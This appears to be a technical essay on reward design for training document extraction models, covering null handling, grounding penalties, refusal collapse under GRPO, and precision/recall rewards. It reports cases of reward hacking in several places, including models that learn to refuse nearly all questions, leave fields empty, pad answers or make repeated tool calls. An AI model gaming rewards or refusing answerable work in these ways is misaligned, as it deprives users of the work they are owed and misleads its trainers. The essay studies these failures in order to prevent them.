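Fact-checking tests came closer to the problem with grounding checks. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 claims that a system must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information. Annotators recorded the sentences that justified the "supported" and "refuted" labels, but recorded no evidence for "not enough info". In the competition based on the dataset, a system earned a point for a correct "supported" or "refuted" label only if it also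 returned a complete set of evidence, while a correct "not enough info" needed none.

The FEVER test set had equal numbers of each label, so answering "not enough info" every time scored 33.33%. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the published baseline, which searched for evidence, scored 27.45%. Eight of the 23 competing teams also scored below 33.33%, so they would have scored higher by answering "not enough info" to every claim.

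Volunteers later reviewed evidence that the competing systems had found for 618 claims. They found 87 "not enough info" labels that should have been "supported" or "refuted", and only three other labelling errors. The organisers had chosen claims that many systems got wrong, so these figures do not give an error rate for the dataset, but they fit the pattern of missing relations in DocRED.

### The missing-value rules of a current benchmark

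LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* (July 2026) gives credit for the blanks that the Message Understanding Conference ignored. Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome for each combination of expected and returned output.

| Answer key | Output | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Matching value | Correct for precision and recall |
| Value | Different value | Miss for both |
| Value | Null or omitted key | Miss for both |
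| Null | Null or omitted key | Correct for both |
| Null | Any value | Miss for both |
| List of records | Some records missing | Each missing record lowers recall only |
| List of records | Extra or duplicate records | Each extra record lowers precision only |
| Null or empty list | Null or empty list | No effect |

For single-valued fields, precision, recall and F1 therefore equal field accuracy. An omission, a misreading and an invention each lower the score by the same amount, which is convenient for comparing systems but does not reflect which error a user would mind most.

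Unlike an empty single-valued field, an empty list can omit many values at once. Suppose an extractor fills ten single-valued fields correctly but returns an empty list where there should be 55 line items with four fields each. Its precision is 10/10 and its recall is 10/230. A gap like this suggests that the system stopped early. LlamaIndex reports that on documents of more than fifty pages, every commercial vision-language model it tested had a recall below 35%, while precision stayed high.

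A correct null in a single-valued field earns credit but a correct empty list does not, so an extractor rewarded by these rules would get no direct credit for recognising that an invoice has no line items. A document scores 0 if the system returns no JSON object, but a valid object with ten nulls scores 0.4 on the invoice. A policy that often breaks the format on large schemas could therefore increase its reward by writing a short, valid record full of nulls. Both rules are reasonable in a benchmark, where the systems are not training on the score.

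### Testing each part of a reward before training

A reward with many parts is harder to judge by inspection. In *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe a LlamaIndex model that transcribes document pages, including tables and charts. They trained it with GRPO on a reward with 34 parts, including twelve penalties. Before training, they tested every part on specially constructed answers. An empty output poses the same problem in transcription as in filling a schema.

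The tests led to three rules:

- **A part with nothing to compare returns 0.** An earlier version returned a fixed middle score, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the summed score.
- **A check on order requires content.** An empty sequence is always in the right order.
- **A check on counts or labels requires correct placement.** Otherwise an answer with every element in the wrong place still scores well.

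The rules have close equivalents in extraction. A record with no dates passes a check that all dates use the right format, and an empty list passes a check for duplicate line items. If each check is worth a tenth of the reward, a record with every field empty gets a fifth of the reward from these two checks alone.

Penalties for incomplete output can also encourage models to omit output entirely. Rangapur and colleagues considered a penalty for unfinished tables. If it applied only to tables without a closing tag, a model would lose less reward by omitting a table than by starting it and stopping halfway. They therefore also compare the number of rows with the number in the reference. An extraction reward has the same flaw if it penalizes a list that stops early but not one that is empty.

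They also multiply the credit for content by a factor that falls as the output gets shorter. This shrinks the credit for a partial answer without pushing it below zero, whereas subtracting points for short pages could let a blank page outscore half a page. For a reference page of 2,000 characters, an output of 1,000 characters keeps all its credit, and one of 500 keeps about 61%. The factor for a blank page is 0.3, but a blank page has no content credit to multiply.

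Scoring outputs one at a time does not show how much each part of the reward will influence training. Under GRPO, a part that hardly varies within a group has little effect, whatever its weight. In one of Rangapur and colleagues' runs, the text-formatting part had the most influence on the ranking within ten steps, and table scores fell. An audit should therefore compare several outputs for the same document.

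### Outputs to score by hand

The table gives the scores of eight simple outputs under four rules. The first six outputs are for the ten-field invoice, and the last two are for a page that contains none of the ten values. The extended rule uses *c* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.5.

| Output | Field accuracy | Grounded precision, 0 if empty | Extended rule, λ = 1 | Extended rule, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
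| All ten fields correct | 1.0 | 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Correct except for a null tax | 0.9 | 1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Correct except for a wrong tax | 0.9 | 0.83 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Correct except for an invented due date | 0.9 | 0.86 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Invoice number only | 0.5 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| All null | 0.4 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Page without values: all null | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Page without values: one invented value | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

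Grounded precision gives the same score to a complete record and to a lone invoice number. Field accuracy gives the same score to all three kinds of single error. The fault in the extended rule with λ = 1 is less obvious: inventing a due date lowers the score by 1.3 points, while omitting the tax lowers it by 1.5. If inventions are worse for the user, λ + *c* has to be greater than 1 + *m*, as it is in the last column.

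A few other outputs are worth scoring before training:

- **Half the line items, an empty list and a padded list.** Half the items should beat an empty list, and padding should not raise the score.
- **"N/A" in every text field.** This should score no better than null in the same fields.
- **A record cut off halfway and a valid record of nulls.** If the nulls win, the policy has a reason to stop trying on long documents.
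- **A correct value that the answer key lacks.** If the null label is unverified, the value should not lose points.

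## What grounding penalties do to a model during training

Scoring outputs by hand shows which ones earn the highest reward, but not which ones a model will learn to produce. During training, the model may not reach the best-scoring behaviour, or it may overshoot it and leave nearly every field blank.

### More missing arguments in event extraction

The most direct evidence comes from Adjali and colleagues' event extractor. It extracts arguments, which are the phrases that fill an event's roles, such as the attacker, target, weapon and place in a report of an attack. Each role holds a list, and an empty list means the same as a null on an invoice, that the document doesn't contain the information.

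The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on seven datasets with six rewards. The last column of the table shows the score an empty output receives when the text contains an event.

| Reward | Calculation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the output parses, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | Six F1 scores for events and arguments, combined | 0 |
| Grounding | ½ × (share of returned event words found in the text + share of returned arguments found in the text) | 0 |
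| Over-generation | 1 − (surplus events + surplus arguments) ÷ (events + arguments in the key), with a minimum of 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | ½ × (events returned ÷ events in the key + arguments returned ÷ arguments in the key), with each ratio capped at 1 | 0 |
| Span precision | Word overlap with the closest argument in the key, minus a deduction for spans that are too long | 0 |

Adjali and colleagues describe coverage as proportional recall, but the formula only compares totals. Four wrong arguments earn as much as four correct ones.

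A model can't earn the grounding reward with an empty output, but it can still earn more by returning fewer arguments. Suppose a report describes one attack with four arguments, and two outputs both identify the attack. The fuller output returns all four arguments but writes the place as "northern Syria" where the text has "the north of Syria", so the place fails both the string search and the comparison with the answer key. The shorter output returns only the attacker.

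| | Fuller output | Shorter output |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for arguments | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Grounding | 0.875 | 1 |
| Over-generation | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.625 |

Adjali and colleagues standardise each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, to stop any single one from dominating. In a group of two, this turns any difference, however small, into +1 and −1. These two outputs therefore tie when only accuracy and grounding are rewarded, although one has three correct arguments and the other has one. Adding the coverage reward breaks the tie in favour of the fuller output. The real groups had four outputs, but a slight difference in grounding could still count as much as a large one in accuracy.

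In the experiment, adding the grounding reward to accuracy and format raised mean F1 from 27.36 to 28.73. It also raised the number of missing arguments by 2,422, more than any other combination the team tested. With all six rewards, F1 reached 30.79 and missing arguments rose by 956.

The grounding reward did little to reduce invented spans (spans that do not appear in the text), which is the problem it targets. Every combination reduced them by between 152 and 196, so grounding removed at most 44 more than the rewards that never check the source. A drop of at least 2,086 in surplus arguments, which outweighed the omissions, better explains its gain in F1.

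The team added each reward separately to the same baseline, so the experiment shows the effect of adding grounding to an accuracy reward. It doesn't show what offset the damage in the full system, because no run used only the accuracy, grounding and coverage rewards together, and adding coverage alone to the baseline also increased missing arguments. Every run included the accuracy reward, so the experiment also can't show what a grounding check would do without an answer key. The accuracy reward includes recall but still did not prevent the omissions.

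The baseline model had also already trained on accuracy and format, and its most common error was returning too much. Almost any correction of that error would also remove some correct arguments. The count of missed arguments covers only events that the model found, so a model that finds more events has more chances to miss arguments. This probably explains little of the rise, because scores for finding events hardly changed.

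The gain in F1 is uncertain. F1 rose on four datasets and fell on the other three. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was on M2E2, a news dataset for which the paper's tables give the full system two different scores, 46.09 and 41.33. The difference between those scores is more than three times the average gain from grounding. The way the team built the groups mattered more than any single reward. The team gave each output in a group a different set of irrelevant event types to ignore, so that the outputs would vary. Without this step, F1 fell from 30.79 to 22.54.

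### Safer facts in long answers

A model writing free text has another way to raise its precision, which is to add facts that are easy to get right. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. (This is not the Chen of the answer-key experiments.) An automatic checker splits each answer into claims and looks for support in web search results. The main part of the reward is

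supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1)

In the paper's comparison of rewards, rewarding precision alone led to longer and more detailed answers, which contradicts the paper's warning that it makes them shorter and less detailed. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often a judging model chose the answer over the original model's.

| Stage of training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
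|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| After reinforcement learning, precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The 1 in the denominator, added to avoid dividing by zero, probably explains part of the increase. One true claim scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. Adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right exceeds the current score. After one correct claim, a second therefore needs only a better than 50% chance of being right, whereas under plain precision it would need to be certain.

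On the ten-field invoice, the same formula gives 0.86 to a complete record and 0.5 to one with only an invoice number. But extractor B, with two correct values, still scores higher than extractor A, with five (0.67 versus 0.63).

The additional facts were often irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the number of supported claims made this worse, and adding a relevance judgment to the reward mostly fixed it. An invoice schema has little room for such filler outside its lists and free-text fields. A model under the same pressure would have fewer alternatives to leaving a field null, so the rise in supported claims may not carry over to extraction.

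Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated the training, and the model gave less detail instead of more. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography and from 20.0 to 18.1 per answer to general factual requests, while precision rose by one to three points. The run is a weak test of the full training's effects because it used about a tenth of the original training steps, updated only a small add-on to the model, and hardly changed the reward.

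Their other measurements suggest that the reward did not cause the loss of detail. In a later run, they tested the model after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. On biographies, supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.3 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 10.1 after reinforcement learning. On the general requests, they fell from 19.8 to 17.1, then rose to 17.6.

The original study has the same pattern, with a drop from 23.5 to 17.5 in the supervised stage. For that stage, Chen and colleagues at Meta generated ten answers to each question and kept the one with the highest precision. They also noticed that more factual answers tend to be shorter, so when they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, they used only pairs of similar length. An extraction team can likewise teach a model to under-extract before any reinforcement learning, by keeping the outputs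 with the best grounding scores as training examples.

Precision can also be high when a model's output has lost nearly all its content. Of the models Amatya and colleagues compared, the one with the highest precision on biographies had been trained mainly on short answers to factual questions. Its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims.

### Models that learn to refuse

The long-answer rewards give no credit for refusing to answer. Amatya and colleagues also reproduced KnowRL, a method for short factual questions, which does give credit. The correctness part of its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each score gives the penalty rule with λ = 2. Shifting every score by the same amount does not affect GRPO training, so the two are equivalent. Refusing has the higher expected score whenever the chance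 of being right is below two thirds.

Four of the five training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. In one, refusals rose from 7% in the first fifth of training to 14%, 34%, 93% and finally 97%. The other run stayed at about 0.2%. It used a lower learning rate and a supervised stage that taught the model to attempt answers. A run with the supervised stage but the higher learning rate went from 0.9% refusals to 98.4%, so the supervised stage was not enough by itself.

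Refusing more often can look like progress, as it does in the model that KnowRL's developers released. On a set of 500 difficult questions, the model's accuracy on those it attempted rose from 2.00% to 5.71%. But its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Under this reward, refusing is the right choice for a model that is nearly always wrong. The higher accuracy is weak evidence of improvement because it is based on only 35 attempts.

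Other work on question answering describes milder versions of the problem. According to *KARL* (2026), explicitly rewarding models for abstaining reduces invented answers, but the models still refuse too often and lose accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) covers models that search for information before answering, and proposes lowering the reward for refusing when refusals become too common during training.

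A rule that favours refusal when the chance of a correct answer is below two-thirds explains why a model declines questions it would probably get wrong, but not why it would also stop answering questions it gets right 95% of the time.

### How the reward and the anchor fade together

Che and colleagues offer an explanation. They study the penalty rule, under which an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *m* = *q*(1 + λ) − λ and pays only if *q* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability *p*, which depends on an adjustable number *v*:

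*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*v*))

The expected reward for the question is therefore *p* × *m*. Training adjusts *v* in proportion to how much a small change in *v* would change this reward. That rate is

*p*(1 − *p*) × *m*

If *m* is positive, the reward always pushes the model towards answering. But the push is close to zero when *p* is close to zero, because a model that almost never answers almost never receives the reward for answering.

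Many training set-ups also have an anchor, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight β. One might expect the anchor to pull harder as the model moves further away. Che and colleagues show that its pull on the gate is

*p*(1 − *p*) × β(*v*₀ − *v*)

where *v*₀ is the starting value. The distance from the start does grow, but it is multiplied by the same vanishing factor. The reason is that this form of KL weights each difference by how often the current model takes the action. Once the model has stopped answering, the loss of its answers counts for almost nothing.

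The table follows one question that the model would get right 95% of the time, with λ = 4.5 and β = 0.01. The model starts with an 88% chance of answering.

| Chance of answering | Shared factor | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0072 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

Both forces push the model in the right direction in every row, but by the last row they are too weak for the model to recover in any ordinary training run.

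The KL penalty for departing from the starting model also stays small, even if the model stops answering entirely. For a model that starts with an 88% chance of answering, abstaining on everything adds 2.12 to the KL divergence, which at β = 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.02 points. The reverse form of KL, which weights differences by the starting model's probabilities, would grow without limit as answers disappeared, but standard training does not use it. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, fades as answers disappear, just as the usual KL penalty does.

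### Three conditions for collapse

This explains why a model that already leaves fields empty keeps doing so. Three conditions must all hold for it to start leaving them empty.

The first is that answering everything loses points on average. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, and the model would get them right 25% of the time, while the other 20% are easy, and it would get them right 95% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average and answering an easy one earns 0.725, so answering everything loses 2.36 points per question. Averaged over all questions, answering only the easy ones would earn 0.145 and abstaining on everything would earn 0. Abstaining on everything therefore gets the model nearly all of the possible improvement over answering everything.

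The second condition is that the questions share a gate. If each question had its own adjustable *v*, training would lower it for the hard questions and raise it for the easy ones, coming close to the optimal rule. In a shared network, an update that makes the model less likely to answer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. The proof assumes that all questions pass through a common signal with a limited range, so the gate can't separate them sharply.

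The third is that the model can choose to abstain during training. A model that must always answer, and reports its confidence separately, can't learn to abstain. Che and colleagues base their proposed fix on this.

In a simulation with an average accuracy of 55%, the model stopped answering entirely under the penalty rule with λ = 4.5, although the best policy would have answered up to 47% of the questions. With λ = 1, the break-even accuracy is 50%, so answering every question no longer loses points on average, and the model did not stop answering.

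#### A reward curve that looks healthy

The mean reward rises during a collapse. In the example above, a model scores −2.36 if it answers every question, −0.24 if it answers a random tenth of them, and −0.02 if it answers one in a hundred. The reward curve would show steady improvement that gradually levels off. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long.

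A model that was learning to abstain selectively would also produce a rising curve, but its reward would eventually climb above zero. The collapsed model's reward can also rise above zero, because the model slowly shifts its few remaining answers towards questions it gets right. Once those answers have a positive average reward, training begins to favour answering again. In simulations, small changes to λ moved this recovery from almost immediate to more than ten million steps away.

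### How group normalisation erases the penalty

The formulas above assume that training uses the reward unchanged. GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation, and Che and colleagues show that this can cancel the effect of the chosen λ.

Suppose only one of a group's eight outputs contains an answer. If the answer is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's advantage is +2.65. If the answer is wrong and λ is 4.5, the rewards are one −4.5 and seven 0s. The mean and standard deviation are both 4.5 times as large in magnitude, so the advantage is −2.65. It would also be −2.65 with λ = 1 or λ = 9. In such a group, a wrong answer counts as much as a right one, so the effective penalty is 1 for any positive λ.

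| Chance of being right | Expected score with λ = 4.5 | Average advantage of a lone answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.85 | −1.06 |
| 70% | −0.65 | +1.06 |
| 90% | +0.45 | +2.12 |

The problem is in the middle row, where training encourages answers with a 70% chance of being right, even though the designer set a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only when that chance is above 82%. While answers are rare, the actual threshold is 50%.

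This holds only when the chance of answering is well below one divided by the group size, so that two answers seldom appear in the same group. When answers are more common, the chosen penalty affects their direction again and pushes the 70% answers back down. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group. So for questions between 50% and 82%, the group size rather than λ determines how often the model answers.

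Normalisation also speeds up the collapse while answers are still fairly common. The model learns nothing from a group in which every output abstains. With an answer rate of one in a thousand and groups of eight, 99.2% of groups are like this. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Adjali and colleagues used for event extraction, discards these groups and generates new ones. This does not help, because the model still changes by the same amount per output generated. It only avoids updates that would have changed nothing.

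### What happened to real language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. They restricted the first token of each reply to two options, answer or refuse, so they could directly read the model's probability of answering. The mix of training questions resembled the example above, with 80% that the model usually got wrong and 20% that it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was λ = 4.5.

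They then measured the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. Before training, the median chance of answering was 1.000. After ten training steps, it was at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to reply, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training, so it could still produce the correct answers.

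In a control experiment, the researchers repeated each run with the same random choices and kept the anchor, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor gradient was below 0.000000001, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

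The larger model was more cautious to begin with. When allowed to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it could. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its median chance of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median recovered to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many easy questions. This was a single run, and it showed no sign of recovery at step 5,000, when a team might have stopped training.

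These runs compared each output with the average of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. Che and colleagues tested that normalisation on a much smaller system, a gate with four trainable parameters attached to a frozen language model. The size of λ made no difference once answers were rare, as predicted. Quadrupling the group size moved the point at which this began by a factor of 3.8. The arithmetic for a lone answer is exact, but its consequences for a full model are still a prediction.

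The experiments show that the collapse can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. They cover one family of models and one kind of task, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering every question would lose points. Refusal was a single token at a fixed position, and the researchers did not test refusals written as ordinary sentences. Other researchers have trained models with λ = 1 and reduced invented answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that those training sets may not have met the first condition, particularly where the model could look things up.

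### From one refusal to many nulls

Applying this to document extraction takes some inference, because a refusal ends the reply, whereas a model that outputs null can still fill the next field. But the third condition is likely to hold, because null is a discrete choice made at the point where a value would begin.

The first condition is easy to meet by accident, because any value returned for an absent field is wrong. On the ten-field invoice, an extractor that fills everything can get at most six values right and has to invent four, so its score is at most 6 − 4λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.5. Absent fields would then have the same effect as the hard questions, making the model reluctant to fill fields in general, including those with values. The proof also requires the starting model to score below zero, so a model that already recognises most absent fields is safer. Extractor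 A, for example, scores below zero only when λ exceeds 2.5.

Whether fields share a gate closely enough is harder to judge. A field's name and the surrounding text give the model plenty of information to distinguish a missing purchase order number from a total printed in bold. But the Qwen models also had plenty of information to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, and that did not prevent the failure within the first few thousand steps.

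Group normalisation should do less damage in extraction if the reward is a sum over all the fields. Suppose a group has eight outputs, their rewards from the other nine fields have a standard deviation of 2, and only one output returns a due date. With λ = 4.5, a correct date adds about 0.4 to that output's advantage and a wrong one subtracts about 1.6. The wrong date still counts nearly four times as much because variation from the other fields keeps the standard deviation from growing in proportion to the penalty. Standardising each field's reward separately would return the effective penalty to one.

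The control experiment would be straightforward to repeat with documents. A team could train the same extractor twice on the same invoices, removing the reward signal from absent fields in the second run, and compare how often the two models return null for fields that have values. If only the first model does this, the penalties for inventing absent values have also taught it to leave out values it could have extracted.

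## Rewarding completeness as well as grounding

Penalties for unsupported values can teach a model to leave fields empty, so the reward also has to give credit for the values it finds. There are several ways to do this, and the model can exploit each of them.

### What recall has to count

The easiest measure of completeness is the number of values returned. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to answer questions, giving a long answer 1 point only if every claim in it was supported. The models learned to make fewer claims. On questions about a supplied document, one model went from 14.2 claims per answer to 5.4, while the share supported rose from 85.2% to 94.0%. This reduced the number of supported claims per answer from about 12 to 5.

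This happened even though the reward deducted up to 0.2 points for answers with little information. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, five claims are all correct 77% of the time and fourteen are all correct 49% of the time. The longer answer loses 0.29 points on average compared with the shorter one, more than the 0.2 points it can gain by avoiding the deduction.

Wang and colleagues then tried two other remedies. One gave a point when a judging model rated the answer more informative than the original model's. This barely raised the number of claims, perhaps because the judging model rated shorter, more accurate answers higher. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, up to a maximum of 1. Answers grew longer, but accuracy was the lowest of all the variants on all three benchmarks.

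The second remedy rewarded wrong claims as well as right ones, a flaw it shares with the coverage reward in Adjali and colleagues' event extractor. On an invoice, ten invented values would receive the full score. Recall must count only values that match the answer key, and each value in the key should match at most once, so that repeating a line item doesn't raise the score.

The matching rule should also depend on the type of field. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One of their rewards required the answer to repeat the tools' results verbatim. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, and training with this reward was the least stable of the variants that penalized extra tool calls. An invoice reward should treat "1,200.00" and "1200" as the same amount but require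 an exact match for the invoice number.

### Why recall alone floods the output

Recall never falls when a model adds a value, so rewarding recall alone does not discourage unnecessary values. In one experiment, Dariani and colleagues rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for the share of required tool calls it made, with no penalty for extra ones. Recall reached 98.25%, but precision fell to 19.70%. The model made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of cases, it used up its budget without answering.

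Replacing recall with F1 fixed this. The model then made 3.06 calls per question and always finished. Precision rose from 85.09% before training to 94.33%, and recall rose from 86.17% to 89.98%. The reward counted repeated calls separately, so each repeat lowered precision. Removing duplicates before computing the reward would have eliminated this penalty.

Document models can take similar shortcuts. Rangapur and colleagues needed a formatting penalty because their formatting tests measured only recall, so a model could have raised its score by styling every line. *AgenticOCR* (2026) trains a model to mark the parts of a page relevant to a question. A box around the whole page would contain every relevant part, so the reward penalizes oversized boxes. It also penalizes overlapping and surplus boxes.

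### F-beta

F-beta combines precision and recall with an adjustable weight, β. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) credits the measure to van Rijsbergen (1974). For extraction, it can be written as

F-beta = (1 + β²) × correct values ÷ (values returned + β² × values present)

With β = 1 this is F1. A higher β gives recall more weight. On the ten-field invoice, extractor A returns seven values, five of them correct, and extractor B returns two, both correct. With β = 2, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.38. With β = 0.5 they nearly tie, at 0.74 and 0.71.

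Adding a value raises F-beta, on average, when its chance of being right exceeds the current score divided by 1 + β². This threshold is at most 1/(1 + β²), a limit that *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) also derives. The limit is 50% for β = 1, 20% for β = 2 and 80% for β = 0.5.

The confidence threshold for returning a value falls with the extractor's score, so F-beta encourages weak extractors to guess more than strong ones. With β = 0.5, an extractor scoring 0.9 should return values with at least a 72% chance of being right, while one scoring 0.5 should return those with at least a 40% chance. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, in the extreme case, a classifier that cannot tell any cases apart gets its best F1 by labelling all of them positive. An extractor whose candidates all had a 10% chance of being right would likewise do best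 by returning every one.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining precision and recall. Its method, FORK, trains models to write long answers. A judging model checks each answer against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should cover. Recall is the weighted share of those points that the answer covers, and precision is the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each point has one unit of credit, divided among the sentences that address it, so sentences that repeat one another are less likely to count as necessary.

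The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions, in percent.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 26.3 |
| Recall only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| Average of precision and recall | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| F1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| F-beta, β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| F-beta, β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

The recall-only reward made answers almost four times as long. A judge without the rubric preferred these answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for answers trained with the F1 reward. Raising β from 1 to 1.25 recovered all the recall of the recall-only reward, and raising it to 2 only lowered precision. A modest β is therefore a sensible starting point, although an invoice field has far less room for padding than a medical answer.

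*A²Search* (2025) uses a different adjustable weight for questions with several valid answers. If at least one answer is right, the reward is

(1 − α) + α × F1

With α = 0.2, one correct answer guarantees 0.8 points however many wrong ones come with it, and the number of answers rose rapidly. An α of 0.4 gave a moderate number, and a large α led to single answers. Guaranteeing a reward for one correct entry would be risky for line items, where the model could add many wrong entries with little penalty.

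### Separate terms for precision and recall

A reward can also add precision and recall together, which makes it easier to see which one is changing. But high precision can then make up for very low recall. An extractor that returns only the invoice number has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/6. Their average is 0.58, whereas F1 is 0.29. In the FORK experiment, the model trained with the averaged reward had the highest precision and the lowest recall of the trained models.

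In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to extract web addresses, file names and other signs of an attack from malicious scripts. Their reward has separate terms for precision and recall, each with a weight of 4, and adds safeguards to both. The other terms cover the format (0.5), whether the script is malicious (1) and whether the model's statements about what it found agree with its output (2).

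If every extracted value is wrong, precision becomes negative, down to −0.45. The penalty is larger when the script contains nothing to extract than when the model misses something real. If the output contains both correct and wrong values, the reward reduces recall:

adjusted recall = recall ÷ (1 + 0.65 × number of wrong values)

Extractor A's two wrong values would cut its recall from 0.83 to 0.36, barely above extractor B's 0.33. This formula is harsh on long lists because it uses the number of errors, not their share. For an invoice with 55 line items, a list with 50 correct items and five wrong ones gets an adjusted recall of 0.21, while a list with 12 correct items and no wrong ones gets 0.22. For line items, the divisor should use the share of wrong entries instead.

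The agreement term checks whether the status the model gives each type of value matches what it returns. The model loses credit if it marks a type of value absent but returns one, or marks it present but returns nothing. An invoice schema with a status for each field could use the same check. But a model can satisfy the check by marking everything absent and returning nothing, so the check should have little weight in a reward that already favours blanks.

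Kim and colleagues did not test the reward terms separately. Precision rose from 31% to 48% when they combined the trained model with text-decoding tools. Supervised training and the tools also contributed to that gain, so it is only weak evidence that the safeguards helped.

### Charging for false nulls

A reward can subtract points each time the model returns null for a value that is in the document, instead of calculating recall for the whole document. This makes it easy to weight fields differently. For lists, the penalty has to apply to every missing record, or an empty list will lose no more points than one missing date.

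The penalty for a false null has to stay smaller than the penalty for a wrong value. Otherwise, when the field is present, guessing will always earn more on average than leaving it empty. Under GRPO, adding the same number to the reward for every possible outcome of a field has no effect on training. Suppose a correct value earns 1, a false null −0.5 and a wrong value −2. Adding 0.5 to each gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Penalizing the false null is therefore the same as rewarding correct values more and penalizing wrong ones less.

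### A minimum recall

A stricter design pays for precision only after recall reaches a minimum. *AdaptR1* (2026) uses such a gate in question answering, where a model earns a bonus for skipping unnecessary reasoning only if its answer is good enough. The same formula adapted to extraction is

reward = recall + ω × recall × precision, if recall is at least τ

reward = recall, if it is lower

With τ = 0.5 and ω = 0.5, extractor A scores 1.13 and extractor B scores 0.33. B gets no credit for its perfect precision because it found only two of the six values.

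Below the minimum, however, this reward depends only on recall, so the quickest way to reach the minimum is to return as many values as possible. Above the minimum, guessing can still raise the expected reward. After five correct values and no wrong ones, returning a candidate for the sixth does so if the candidate has more than a 22% chance of being right. A designer who wants fewer guesses therefore has to penalize wrong values both below and above the minimum. The minimum also has to be reachable, because if every output for a long document falls below it, precision has no effect on training for that document.

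*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training models on one or a few GPUs, recommends gating a multi-part reward on correctness once a model has learned to exploit it. A gate may take some tuning, since the book describes debugging such a reward over five versions of a search agent.

### Small credit for true nulls

ReceiptBench, a benchmark of 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills, comes with a reward that treats true and false nulls differently. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning* (a different Wang), score 19 fields and average the results:

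| Answer key | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Value | 0 to 1, depending on the match |
| Value | Blank | 0 |
| Blank | Blank | 0.3 |
| Blank | Value | −0.5 |

They kept the credit for a true null small so that the model would not learn to leave every field blank. On the ten-field invoice, with exact matching, extractor A would average 0.54, B 0.32 and C 0.12, which is the order most users would want.

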